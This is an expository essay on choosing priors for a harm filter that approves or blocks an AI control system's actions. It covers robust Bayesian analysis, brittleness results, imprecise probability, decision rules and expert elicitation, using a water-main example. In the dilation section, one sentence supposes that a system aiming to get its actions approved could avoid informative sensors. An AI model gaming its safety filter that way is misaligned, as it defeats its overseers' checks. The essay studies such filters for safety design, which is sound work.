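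A large system would have to estimate the two sums from theories drawn at random from the posterior. A thousand draws will usually miss a theory with a weight of one in 100,000, even though a c of 8 would multiply its odds by 65,536. If the draws miss such a theory, the calculation would overstate how far the verdict is from reversing.

### Minimising the worst expected loss

The engineers still have to choose an action when the priors lead to different conclusions. *Adversarial Meta-Learning of Gamma-Minimax Estimators That Leverage Prior Knowledge* (Qiu and Luedtke, 2020) studies gamma-minimax rules, which minimize the worst expected loss across the class. Gamma is the traditional name for the class of priors and is unrelated to the limit gamma in the total-mass rule.

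Suppose a burst main means a loss of 100 and leaving the valve open means a loss of 5. Under the language 2 prior alone, a fast closure has an expected loss of about 0.7, so the engineers should close the valve. The worst prior within two bits gives T a weight of 0.2, which raises the average probability of harm to 0.081 and the expected loss to 8.1. The gamma-minimax choice is therefore to leave the valve open.

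With these losses, gamma-minimax amounts to an averaging filter that uses the worst prior in the class and sets C at 5/100, or 0.05. But gamma-minimax can also account for the danger of doing nothing. If the valve would isolate a serious leak and leaving it open carries a loss of 20, the rule closes the valve, while a filter with C fixed at 0.05 would still block the closure.

A relative cut-off already uses the worst theory in the plausible set, so using the worst prior as well adds a second layer of caution. For S and T, checking every prior within two bits has the same effect as lowering alpha from 0.1 to 1/145. That alpha admits F, the false theory about valve movements, as well as T, so the filter again blocks every movement.

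Averaging within each prior and then taking the highest average does better here. With c at 2, the highest average is 0.081 for the fast closure and 0.034 for an ordinary valve movement when F is the rival theory, so with C at 0.05 the filter blocks only the fast closure. This separation depends on these numbers and disappears once c reaches about 2.3.

Qiu and Luedtke judge a rule by its average loss over all the data that might arrive. They use neural networks to compute such rules for classes of priors that fix only certain averages, and test the rules on estimating entropy and on a prediction problem from biodiversity research. A filter that searches for the worst prior after seeing the data is stricter, and for some classes no amount of data is enough to pass it.

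### Brittleness

Bayesian answers are stable when there are few possible outcomes. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, give the example of a bag of 102 coins, one of which always lands heads while the rest are fair. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses ten heads in a row. The probability that it is the unfair coin is about 0.91, and miscounting the bag as 100 coins hardly changes this.

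Owhadi and colleagues then consider data that can take a continuous range of values, such as pressure readings. A model gives a distribution of readings for each value of some unknown quantity, and a prior weights those values. They let each distribution change, as long as the probability of any event changes by no more than some small amount. The class contains every prior over these altered distributions that stays this close to the original.

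Their first theorem applies to models that give very little probability to any sufficiently narrow interval of readings, as most models do. If the instruments are precise enough, the posterior answers across the class cover the whole range that was possible under the original prior, however small the permitted change and however many readings there are. Two people with almost identical models and the same data can therefore reach opposite conclusions.

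A second theorem covers classes of priors that fix only a limited number of facts about the distributions, such as the prior for their mean and variance. Under weak conditions, the posterior answer can again fall anywhere between the lowest and highest possible values. Suppose the readings lie between 0 and 1 and every prior in the class is uniform for their mean. Before any data, the expected mean is one half. After one reading, accurate to one part in a million, some prior in the class puts the expected mean above 0.9. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013), a longer paper by the same three researchers, gives the general proofs.

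The proof of the first theorem changes the model's probabilities only in a very narrow range around the observed data. Suppose the data are a single reading of 0.5. For nearly every value of the unknown, the altered model divides the probability of readings very close to 0.5 by a billion. For the most extreme values, it changes nothing. The range is so narrow that the original and altered models give almost the same probability to every event. But after a reading of 0.5, the extreme values get nearly all the posterior weight in the altered model, because the reading is far more probable under them than under the other values.

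Wallstrom and Higdon (2013), in *Is Bayesian inference "brittle"?*, do this with four readings between 0.15 and 0.40. An ordinary analysis estimates the unknown at 0.26, close to the true value of 0.30. Adding notches at all four readings, for every value of the unknown below 0.99, forces the estimate above 0.99. Yet if the unknown were 0.99, the chance of four readings that low would be about 10^(−38).

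Owhadi and colleagues also test whether limiting the notches would help. They require every distribution to give the data a probability within a factor r of some reference value, and ask how probable a high reading could be. In their example, the highest answer before the data is 0.5. After the data it is

1 / (1 + r^(−2))

When r is 1, the answer stays at 0.5, but only because every distribution gives the data the same probability, so nobody can learn from the data. The answer is 0.8 when r is 2 and 0.99 when r is 10. They conclude that learning and robustness conflict.

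The factor r changes the odds as much as a language change of log₂ r bits in each direction. But doubt about the model can apply to every reading, while a language change happens only once. If each reading's probability is uncertain by a factor of 1.1, the highest answer is 0.87 after ten readings and above 0.9999 after fifty.

### Which nearby priors are reasonable

Wallstrom and Higdon accept the proofs but deny that they count against Bayesian inference, because the notches sit exactly where the data fell. They argue that nobody would know where to put the notches before seeing the data, or believe in them afterwards. Owhadi and colleagues answer that the worst prior in this kind of analysis always depends on the data, so the objection would rule out robust Bayesian analysis altogether.

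That answer is only partly convincing. The worst prior within c bits of language 2 does depend on the data, but the engineers could have defended every prior in that class in advance, which they could not have done for a notch at a reading they had not yet seen. The statistician Larry Wasserman was less satisfied with the defence of Bayesian methods, and wrote in December 2013 that the brittleness results "remain unanswered in my opinion" (*Wasserman on Wasserman*).

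The statistician Michael Evans, reviewing a companion paper for *Mathematical Reviews*, objects that brittleness is trivial when the class is large enough to include priors that put all their weight on an extreme answer. He adds that real measurements have limited precision, so every practical problem is finite. Sensitivity to the prior is expected when the truth lies where the prior gave little weight, and Evans recommends checking for such a conflict directly.

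In *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference: An Update* (2015), Owhadi and Scovel agree that rounding the data coarsely enough restores robustness but also limits how closely the posterior can approach the truth. Fixing more facts about the distributions also improves robustness. In the example with one reading, their formula guarantees an expected mean above 0.9 at a precision of one part in a million if the class fixes one average, but the same guarantee requires about one part in 10^23 if the class fixes five.

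The measure of closeness also decides the outcome. Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, compares log-likelihoods, so a notch that divides the probability of the observed reading by a billion is a change of about 30 bits, not a tiny one. Sprungk proves that small changes to the prior then have limited effects:

change in posterior ≤ (2 / Z) × change in prior

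We measure both changes by the largest difference in the probability of any event. Z is the average likelihood of the data under the prior, scaled so that no likelihood exceeds 1. If Z is 0.01, changing the prior by 0.0001 changes the posterior by at most 0.02. As data accumulate, Z usually falls and the limit becomes looser. No measure of such changes is generally accepted. Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks*, question whether the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Watson and Holmes use, is the right one.

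For a harm filter, the bounded class avoids the notches because it changes the theories' weights but not their predictions. The odds between any two theories therefore change by a factor of at most 4^c, whatever the data are. A simplicity prior also gives less weight to notched theories, because a program has to state where each notch goes. Specifying notches at ten readings of 20 bits each would typically add about 200 bits to the program's length.

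One of Owhadi and Scovel's results remains a concern. Suppose a prior gives no weight to the true theory or anything close to it. Mixing in a one-in-a-million weight on the truth changes the prior by at most one in a million, yet learning from data eventually leads to the truth under the new prior and never does under the old one. This change would fix the earlier filter, which considered two biased coins but not a fair one. The statistician Christian Hennig replied to their post that sensible people would avoid a prior that rules out a serious candidate. Owhadi and Scovel answered that the problem remains when the model leaves out the truth, even if the prior looks reasonable.

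### Neural networks with several priors

Researchers have begun to apply the same check to neural networks. In credal Bayesian deep learning, they train several Bayesian neural networks, each with a different prior over its weights, and treat the resulting predictions as a range. Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025), in *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications*, describe this as bringing Bayesian sensitivity analysis to deep learning. They also say it can need a lot of computing, and they propose substitutes that need less. One of these trains a single network and allows controlled changes to its predicted probabilities.

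The class of priors is largely improvised. The original proposal did not list its priors, so *probly* (2026), a software library, uses ten normal distributions centred on zero. Their standard deviations run from 0.1 to 3.0 for one set of images and from 0.01 to 0.15 for another. The program chooses the label whose lowest probability across the ten resulting networks is highest. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) likewise argues that the set of priors still depends on random initialisation and that the computation required limits practical use.

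These classes are hard to compare with a difference of a few bits between languages. At zero, the narrowest curve in the first set is 30 times as high as the widest, a difference of 4.9 bits per weight, or 4.9 million bits for a network with a million weights. Even so, the program checks only ten priors, and a prior between them might give a different answer.

Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, avoid priors. They keep every distribution whose likelihood is at least a fixed fraction of the highest likelihood, then choose the decision whose tail of worst outcomes is least bad across that set. The size of the set and the size of the tail are separate settings, so a designer can be cautious about ignorance without being equally cautious about known risks.

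They tested this on a simulated car that must reach a target. The short route crosses three hazardous squares and crashes in about 27 per cent of drives, but still has the better average reward. An agent that maximised estimated average reward always took it. An agent that was cautious about bad outcomes but trusted its best estimate of the crash rate took it as long as the data contained no crash. The agent that considered the whole set of plausible crash rates never crashed. With a cut-off of one tenth, for instance, ten safe crossings of a square still leave crash rates of up to 21 per cent in the set.

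Their method was also better at recognising when an image was unfamiliar. On one test it scored 0.93, compared with 0.87 for the networks with different priors, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Löhr and colleagues point out that networks trained on the same data may agree even about an image unlike any they have seen.

The approach works in the driving task because the only unknowns are the crash rates of particular squares. The unknowns would not be limited in this way if the filter considered every theory a program can express. S, T and F fit the valve records equally well, so a filter that tested only likelihood would keep all three, along with every variant in which the next new action ends in disaster.

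## Imprecise probability: holding a set of priors as the belief

Robust Bayesian analysis uses a set of priors as a precaution. One right prior may exist, but analysts cannot identify it, so they check a range of similar priors. The statistician Peter Walley and the philosopher Isaac Levi held that no single prior need be right, and that when the evidence is too weak to single out one probability, the set itself is the belief.

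A puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961 shows how the two views differ, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Under a single prior, the first choice makes sense only if red is more probable than blue, and the second only if blue is more probable than red. These people would be making a mistake if their beliefs rested on one right prior, but if their belief is a set in which blue has any probability from 0 to 2/3, they are just avoiding the bets whose odds the evidence leaves open.

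A harm filter's estimate of 0.05 may likewise come from thousands of valve movements or only from the lengths of two descriptions. The number is the same either way, but a set of probabilities can show the difference by being narrow in the first case and wide in the second.

### Lower and upper probability

The lower probability of an event is the lowest probability that any prior in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the highest:

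lower P(X) = min of p(X) over all p in the set

upper P(X) = max of p(X) over all p in the set = 1 − lower P(not X)

To learn from data, we apply Bayes' rule to each prior separately and keep the resulting set of posteriors. We discard any prior that gave the data zero probability.

The set can contain the priors of both engineers, who began at 4 to 1 and 16 to 1 in favour of sound pipes. The probability that higher pressure bursts a main then ranges from 0.027 to 0.068 before the sensor check, and from 0.068 to 0.155 after one abnormal reading. A filter that compares the upper probability with a harm threshold C of 0.10 allows the pressure increase before the reading and blocks it afterwards.

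The arithmetic is the same as in a robustness check. If the range includes C in a robustness check, the engineers can hope that more thought about their prior will settle the matter. But if the set is their whole belief, more thought will not help, and they need a rule for acting on a set.

### What each decision rule would let through

Several such rules exist. Suppose a leak is weakening the main, so doing nothing carries a 0.10 chance of a burst. The control system can instead shut the valve quickly or send the water through an old bypass. Under theory S, the pipes are flexible, so they can absorb a surge but are weak under the steady load of the bypass. Under theory T, the pipes are stiff, which makes the bypass safe and a fast closure dangerous. The set contains every prior that gives T a weight between 0.1 and 0.4.

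| Action | Burst if S | Burst if T | Range over the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast closure | 0.001 | 0.40 | 0.041–0.161 |
| Bypass | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.08–0.11 |
| Do nothing | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Worst-case expected utility, also called gamma-maximin, is the gamma-minimax rule stated in terms of gains instead of losses. If all that matters is whether the main bursts, it picks the action with the lowest upper probability of a burst, which is to do nothing.

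E-admissibility, which Levi advocated, permits an action if it is best under at least one prior in the set. The fast closure is best when T's weight is below about 0.24 and the bypass is best above that, so the rule permits both. It rules out doing nothing, which is not best under any prior.

Maximality rejects an action only if a single other action beats it under every prior in the set. The fast closure beats doing nothing when T's weight is low, and the bypass beats doing nothing when the weight is high, but neither does so under every prior. Maximality therefore accepts all three actions.

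*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) shows the same pattern with six bets on a coin whose chance of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70. The worst-case rule chooses a bet that pays 2.35 whether the coin lands heads or tails, although under every prior in the set some other bet has a higher expected payout. E-admissibility accepts three of the other bets, and maximality accepts those three and the 2.35 bet. Interval dominance, a still weaker rule, rejects a bet only if its best expected payout is below another bet's worst, and it accepts five of the six. Every E-admissible action is also maximal, as *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) notes, because E-admissibility requires a single prior under which the action does at least as well as all its rivals, while maximality allows a different prior for each rival.

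For a harm filter, E-admissibility and maximality are dangerously permissive. Both let the fast closure through at an upper probability of 0.161, because one optimistic prior is enough to support it. Troffaes points out that a larger set of priors makes these rules accept more actions, so greater ignorance would make the filter less strict. These rules are better suited to shortlisting actions for a person than to giving final approval.

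The worst-case rule has a weakness when decisions come in sequence. The philosopher Adam Elga imagined two bets on a coin about which nothing is known. One loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. Each bet alone has a worst expected result of −10, so the rule refuses each in turn, although accepting both guarantees a profit of 5. Elga argued that no rule for imprecise beliefs could rule out refusing both bets, but accepted in an erratum that one kind of rule can. A filter that checks one action at a time can still fail in the same way. It may block opening a relief valve because that is unsafe under one theory, and block starting a pump because that is unsafe under another, even though doing both would be safe under either theory.

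### The imprecise Dirichlet model

Walley's best-known set of priors applies to repeated trials, such as ordinary valve movements. We can describe a simple prior for the rate of harm with two numbers: a starting estimate, m, and a strength, s, which measures how firmly the prior holds to that estimate. After N trials with k harms, the probability of harm on the next trial is

(s × m + k) / (s + N)

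The prior acts like s imaginary earlier trials, a fraction m of which did harm. The imprecise Dirichlet model fixes s and lets m take every value between 0 and 1. Before any trials, the probability of harm could then be anything. After N trials without harm, the lower probability is 0 and the upper probability is

s / (N + s)

The upper probability of harm falls below a threshold C of 0.001 after 1,000 harm-free trials if s = 1, and after 1,999 if s = 2. The set with s = 1 includes the Jeffreys prior, and the set with s = 2 includes the uniform prior, both at m = 1/2. In each case, the upper probability after harm-free trials is exactly twice the estimate from that prior alone.

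The model avoids a fault of single priors, their dependence on how people group events into classes. *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009) observes that this grouping determines what counts as an even spread of starting weight. Suppose s is 1 and the classes are "burst" and "no burst". With equal starting weights, the estimate after 1,000 harm-free trials is 0.5/1,001, or 0.0005. If the engineers list bursts at four different joints as separate classes, bursts get four fifths of the starting weight instead of half, and the estimate rises to 0.0008. If C is 0.0007, the regrouping reverses the verdict. The model's upper probability is 1/1,001 under either grouping. In *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (2022), Bradley uses theorems by Gert de Cooman and colleagues to show that the model can learn from data without depending on the grouping, and that no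 single prior is independent of grouping in this way.

Someone still has to choose s, and the choice matters most for harms that have never happened. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) studies cases where several parts fail from one shared cause and engineers can put limits on the starting estimate. It finds that the usual s of 2 "learns too fast" when the record contains no failures.

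Suppose the engineers are confident that the burst rate is at most 0.01, so they cap m at that value. With s at 2, the upper probability is 0.02/(N + 2), which falls below 0.001 after 19 harm-free trials. Yet if the true rate were 0.01, 19 trials would pass without a burst 83 per cent of the time. With s at 100, the filter would need 901 harm-free trials.

Models for continuous measurements leave the modeller with a similar choice. *Imprecise Dirichlet Process with application to the hypothesis test* (2014) calls its prior one of "near-ignorance" because the modeller still has to supply a parameter. The parameter's influence vanishes as data accumulate, but a filter has to produce verdicts before then.

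These models also assume that the next trial is like the earlier ones. They quantify how much evidence a thousand slow closures provide about the next slow closure, but not about a fast one.

### Why admitting every language blocks everything

A set of priors seems to offer a way out of the dispute over description languages, since the engineers could admit all of them and favour none. That set is too large to learn from:

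1. Choose any hazard theory that the data have not refuted outright. Suppose the data count against it by 500 bits.
2. Build a language that states this theory in one bit and adds 520 bits to the description of every other theory. The language can still express everything.
3. Under this language's prior, the odds in favour of the hazard theory start at 2^519 to 1 or more. After the data, they are still at least 2^19, or about 500,000 to 1.
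4. If the theory says that the proposed action is certain to do harm, this prior gives harm a probability of almost 1. The upper probability is therefore almost 1, and languages with a stronger bias bring it closer still.

More data do not help. If they add another 1,000 bits of evidence against the theory, the set also contains a language with 1,000 more bits of bias toward the theory, which cancels them. For every action, some unrefuted theory predicts harm, so the filter permanently blocks every action.

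Philosophers call this belief inertia. In a standard example, someone knows nothing about a coin's bias, so their set includes every prior over it. A thousand tosses produce 500 heads and 500 tails. Each prior's prediction for the next toss moves towards one half, but for any number between 0 and 1, some prior responds so little to evidence that its prediction is still that number. The range of predictions therefore hasn't changed. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, argues that the problem affects nearly every belief. If the set must include every prior compatible with the evidence, then the probability of any claim stays completely open unless the evidence logically settles it.

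Walley accepted this result for what he called "complete ignorance", and thought such sets had little practical use. The philosopher James Joyce accepts it for the coin because, he argues, someone who knows nothing about the coin also doesn't know how tosses should change their opinion. That may be right about ignorance, but a harm filter that used such a set would block everything, so its designers have to leave some priors out.

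### Ways to restore learning

Vallinder proves that excluding priors with extreme starting estimates is not enough to make the upper probability fall as evidence accumulates. Suppose the set keeps only priors that start with an estimate of harm between 0.01 and 0.30, but allows any strength. A prior that starts at 0.30 with a strength of one million is still at 0.2997 after 1,000 harm-free trials, and stronger priors stay even closer to 0.30. The upper probability therefore stays at 0.30.

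Bradley attributes inertia to the strength, s, rather than to the starting estimate. Capping s restores learning even if the starting estimates range from 0 to 1. The imprecise Dirichlet model avoids inertia this way.

For description languages, the matching cap lets a language differ from some reference by at most c bits. If c is 20, the languages in the set can disagree by up to 40 bits about the odds between two theories. Data can close that gap unless the theories have made the same predictions so far, as S and T have. Even then, the cap helps by keeping the upper probability away from 1. For languages within two bits of language 2, for example, the average probability that the fast closure bursts the main is at most 0.081, however long the valve goes untested.

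No evidence determines the cap itself. Bradley defends the choice of s as a matter of how cautious a person wishes to be, on which people may reasonably differ. Vallinder thinks that choosing the set subjectively loses much of the advantage over choosing a prior subjectively. Both points seem fair, but a harm filter's designers already make one choice of this kind when they set C. They can defend s in similar terms, as the number of imaginary accidents that a clean record has to outweigh, which is much easier than a cap in bits to explain to the people whose water supply depends on the choice.

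Another reply is to drop the priors that predicted the data badly. In the version that Vallinder discusses, a prior stays in the set only if it gave each new piece of evidence a probability above some cut-off. The result can then depend on the order in which the evidence arrives. Suppose the cut-off is 0.25, and a prior gives sensor alarm A a probability of 0.2, alarm B a probability of 0.6, and the two together a probability of 0.18. If A comes first, the prior is dropped. If B comes first, the prior stays in the set, because it gave B a probability of 0.6 and then gives A a probability of 0.18/0.6, or 0.3.

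The rule can also remove every prior from the set, because any long record is improbable under every prior. A cut-off relative to the best-predicting prior would always leave at least one. But neither version deals with untried actions, because a prior that strongly favours T has predicted the sensor readings as well as one that favours S.

The designers might instead accept inertia and name a default action, such as leaving every valve alone or calling an operator, which the system takes whenever the filter blocks its proposal. This works when the default is safe, but in the leaking main example, doing nothing carried a 0.10 chance of a burst. And if the set admits every language, some prior assigns probability 1 to a burst if the system does nothing, so the upper probability of a burst is as high for the default as for any other action. The designers have to exempt the default from the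 filter, which means they have judged it safe for reasons that don't come from the set of priors.

### When evidence widens the range

Learning can also make a set of priors less informative. Suppose a timer leaves a drain valve open on half of all days, at random. Starting a pump causes harm with probability 0.16 if the valve is open and never if it is shut. Before anyone looks at the control panel, every prior gives harm a probability of 0.08, so a filter with C = 0.10 allows the pump to start.

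A lamp on the panel shows the valve's position, but nobody remembers whether a lit lamp means open or shut. Let x be the probability that lit means open, and let the set include every x from 0.1 to 0.9. The lamp is lit half the time whatever x is, so

P(open | lit) = 0.5x / 0.5 = x

P(open | dark) = 1 − x

The probability of harm ranges from 0.016 to 0.144 whether the lamp is lit or dark. The filter now blocks the pump either way, although it would have allowed the pump if nobody had looked at the lamp.

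This widening is called dilation. The philosopher Roger White used a similar case, with a painted coin, as an objection to imprecise probability. If the engineers know that the range will be 0.016 to 0.144 after they look, it is hard to see why they should trust the exact 0.08 beforehand. I. J. Good proved, roughly, that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision for someone with a single prior. This result can fail under dilation, which would give a system aiming to get its actions approved a reason to avoid informative sensors.

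Defenders reply that the two outcomes only look alike. With a prior that puts x at 0.9, the estimate of harm rises when the lamp is lit and falls when it is dark. With a prior that puts x at 0.1, the opposite happens. Each prior's estimates still average to 0.08. The interval does not show this connection, so the full set, not the interval, represents the belief. In *Comparative Opinion Loss*, Eva and Stern argue that similar losses of opinion occur in a much broader class of theories, so giving up sets of probabilities would not avoid the problem.

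The reply explains why the interval widens, but a filter that compares the upper probability with C uses only the interval. The filter could avoid the reversal by judging whole plans in advance, because the plan "start the pump whatever the lamp shows" has a probability of harm of exactly 0.08 under every prior.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and collaborators have built this kind of consistency into infra-Bayesianism, a general theory of agents designed for cases where the true theory is too complicated to be on any list. The agent assigns weights to some of its uncertainty, as in ordinary Bayesian reasoning. It leaves the rest, often called Knightian uncertainty, unweighted and judges each plan by its worst result over that part.

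In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues pair each probability distribution in the set with a number called the offset. When an observation rules out some possibilities, an ordinary update discards them, but the infra-Bayesian update adds their expected value to the offset, so they still count when the agent compares its options.

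The lamp shows what this changes. Let blocking the pump be as bad as a 0.10 chance of harm, and suppose the system would also have started the pump if the lamp had been dark. That branch contributes 0.08 × (1 − x) to the expected loss, and the offset keeps it. When the lamp is lit, the options are

start: 0.08x + 0.08 × (1 − x) = 0.08

block: 0.05 + 0.08 × (1 − x), which is at most 0.122

Starting the pump has the better worst case, so the agent keeps to the plan it would have made before looking. With an ordinary update, the agent would have compared 0.144 with 0.10 and blocked the pump.

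Aryal and colleagues built the first working agent of this kind, for problems with a finite number of outcomes and no changing state. When all the uncertainty is given probability weights, the agent behaves like an ordinary Bayesian. In a test environment with Knightian uncertainty, it had a smaller worst-case shortfall than standard reinforcement learning agents. It also made the best choice in Newcomb's problem, where the contents of a box depend on a prediction of what the agent will do.

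The designer still decides which uncertainties get weights. If the designer combines the priors from languages 1 and 2 in a weighted mixture, the agent averages over them. If the designer leaves them unweighted, the agent judges each action by whichever prior makes it look worse. A language the designer did not think to include has no influence in either case.

### Learning when theories are only partial

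Several recent results concern agents whose theories are deliberately incomplete. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), Appel and Kosoy let each theory assign a set of probability distributions to each action. A theory might give ordinary probabilities for how a robot's arm moves, but only limits on what the people around the robot will do. An adversary then chooses freely within those limits.

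This weakens the requirement that the list contain the truth. In the earlier example, a filter whose list contained only two biased coins never learned that the real coin was fair. A single partial theory, that the chance of heads lies somewhere between the two biases, would have covered the fair coin.

Appel and Kosoy measure success by regret:

regret = n × V* − expected total reward over n rounds

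V* is the reward per round that the best action guarantees under the true partial theory. The upper and lower bounds are not tight, but they determine for which lists of theories an agent can keep regret growing more slowly than n raised to some power below 1. The algorithm is not computationally efficient.

In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) found an efficient algorithm for the special case where each theory is a set of linear equations connecting the action to the average outcome. Its regret after n rounds grows roughly as the square root of n, which is close to the best possible. The average regret per round therefore shrinks by about a factor of ten between round 100 and round 10,000. Several small extensions of the problem are NP-hard.

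These guarantees do not suit a harm filter as they stand. In the simpler version of their algorithm, which Kosoy and Pathak use to introduce the method, the learner repeats one action for a block of rounds, averages the outcomes, and enlarges its estimate of what is possible if the average falls outside it. If it has no estimate for an action, it tries that action. Otherwise it takes the action with the best worst case under an optimistic estimate. A harm filter is meant to prevent this kind of trial. Like the earlier limit on prediction errors, the regret bound limits only a total. Ignoring constant factors, a bound of 100 over 10,000 rounds allows a hundred rounds with the worst possible result. The designer must also supply a list of theories that includes a true one, though the theories may be partial.

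### Ignorance inside a universal prior

A prior over all programs is itself somewhat imprecise. Some programs predict for a while and then run forever without producing another symbol, and no general method can identify them in advance. The mixture's predicted probabilities therefore add up to less than 1. Researchers have often interpreted the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies.

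In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter propose treating it as ignorance instead. Suppose programs with 10 per cent of the weight predict that the fast closure will burst the main, programs with 60 per cent predict that it will not, and programs with the remaining 30 per cent stop without making a prediction. The set contains every way of dividing that 30 per cent between the two outcomes, so the probability of a burst ranges from 0.1 to 0.4. The usual remedy is to ignore the programs that make no prediction and rescale, which gives 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14. If C is 0.2, a rule that uses the rescaled estimate allows the closure, while a rule that uses the upper probability blocks it.

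Wyeth and Hutter show that the worst expected value over this set equals a Choquet integral, a way of averaging that still works when probabilities do not add up to 1. If rewards are never negative and can be zero, the result matches the standard definition of value for AIXI. Under suitable conditions, a program can approximate the worst-case value from below, with estimates that only rise. For a filter that values the absence of harm, stopping this calculation early would err on the side of caution. However, a filter needs updated probabilities to compare with C, and after updating on data, the probabilities themselves often can no longer be approximated from below.

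The paper suggests looking for a principled way to rescale, and does not claim that the ignorance reading justifies pessimism. Its set is also too narrow to cover the dispute over languages. The programs keep their usual length-based weights, so changing the language changes both the predictions and how much probability is missing. The set allows for programs that make no prediction, but not for programs with too little weight, so T adds little to the upper probability if it is long in the chosen language.

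## Asking people and language models for the prior

Theory T gets little weight in language 2 because that language has no word for water hammer. A hydraulic engineer could supply the missing knowledge directly by saying how often a fast closure would burst the main. Statisticians call this prior elicitation. They question an expert and turn the answers into a probability distribution. Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Prior knowledge elicitation*, trace the practice back to the 1960s. It usually takes two people, the expert and an analyst who asks the questions.

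### From a few answers to a distribution

Few people can describe a whole distribution, so the analyst asks about a few points on it. Suppose the unknown is the share of fast closures that would burst the main. The analyst asks for a rate that the true one is equally likely to be above or below, and the engineer says 0.05. The analyst then asks for a rate that the true one has only a 5 per cent chance of exceeding, and the engineer says 0.20. A simple curve fits both answers:

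P(rate > r) = (1 − r)^13.5

The average rate under this curve is about 0.069. As feedback, the analyst tells the engineer something the curve implies but the engineer did not state, such as a 24 per cent chance of a rate above 0.10. If that seems wrong, the engineer changes an answer and the analyst refits the curve.

A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve, also fits the same two answers. It gives a 0.7 per cent chance of a rate above 0.4, compared with 0.1 per cent for the first curve. The engineer has said nothing that favours either curve, so the analyst's choice between them changes the probability of the most dangerous rates by a factor of about seven.

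When several experts are asked for a prior, someone has to combine their answers. *Had enough of experts?* (Selby, Iwashita and colleagues, 2024) summarises the main methods. The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), developed by the statisticians Jeremy Oakley and Anthony O'Hagan, relies on discussion. The experts first get a short course in probability. In one version, each expert then places chips in bins to build a histogram, and a facilitator leads a discussion towards a single distribution. The Delphi method replaces the discussion with rounds of anonymous feedback.

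Roger Cooke's method, also known as the classical model, uses scores instead. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for some seed questions, whose true answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. If an expert is perfectly calibrated, 5 per cent of the true answers should fall below the 5th percentile, 45 per cent in each of the two middle ranges, and 5 per cent above the 95th. The calibration score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss this pattern by at least as much as the expert being scored did.

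Suppose two engineers each answer ten seed questions. The true answers fall in the first engineer's four ranges 1, 5, 4 and 0 times, which gives a calibration score of about 0.68. They fall in the second engineer's ranges 2, 3, 3 and 2 times, which gives about 0.10. An expert's weight is the calibration score times a measure of how narrow the expert's intervals are, so if the engineers' intervals are equally narrow, the first gets nearly seven times the weight of the second. Experts who score below a cut-off get no weight.

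### How well experts judge their own uncertainty

*Expert Elicitation*, a review of 33 applications of Cooke's method from 2006 to early 2015, found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. Experts tend to make their intervals too narrow, so *Health Opportunity Costs* asked clinicians and policy specialists for 80 per cent intervals, which typically show less overconfidence.

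Weighting experts by their scores on seed questions does seem to help, although early comparisons overstated the benefit. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that these comparisons tested the combined answers on the same seed questions used to set the weights. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017) instead set the weights on 80 per cent of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. Score-based weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, compared with 32 of 33 when the same questions were used for both steps.

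Individual scores are still noisy. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate by Bolger and Rowe that an analyst would need 1,546 judgments to detect a difference of 0.1 in calibration. Studies often use about ten seed questions.

For a harm filter, combining experts' distributions has the same drawback as averaging over a committee. If one engineer in ten expects water hammer, Cooke's method may also drop that engineer for giving poor answers about something else. A cautious designer could keep the ten distributions separate and treat them as a class of priors.

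The list of options also affects the answers. In *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) show that people's probabilities lean towards an equal split across the events the analyst lists. They suggest that people start from equal probabilities and then adjust too little. For example, someone asked whether Sunday will be the hottest day of next week may start from one half, because the answer is yes or no, but may start from one seventh if asked which day will be the hottest.

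*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses a model in which a stated probability mixes the two influences. In its simplest form, with K options on the list,

stated probability = λ × (1/K) + (1 − λ) × considered belief

Suppose λ is 0.1 and an engineer's considered belief in a burst is 0.02. If the form offers "burst" and "no burst", the engineer will state a probability of 0.068 for a burst. If it offers "burst", "valve sticks", "pump trips", "pressure alarm" and "nothing unusual", the engineer will state 0.038. If the harm threshold C is 0.05, a filter using these numbers would block the closure with the short form and allow it with the long one.

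A later replication, *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, supports the effect but finds that it depends more on context than expected. Asking for a range of probabilities does not avoid the effect. In *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, people's lower and upper probabilities also shifted with the list of possibilities. An engineer's answer can therefore depend on how someone divides the possibilities, just as a cut-off rule's result can.

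### Why rare harms are hard to judge

Seed questions need known answers, so they concern things people have already measured. An engineer who does well on questions about the flow rates of ordinary pumps may still be a poor judge of a failure nobody has seen.

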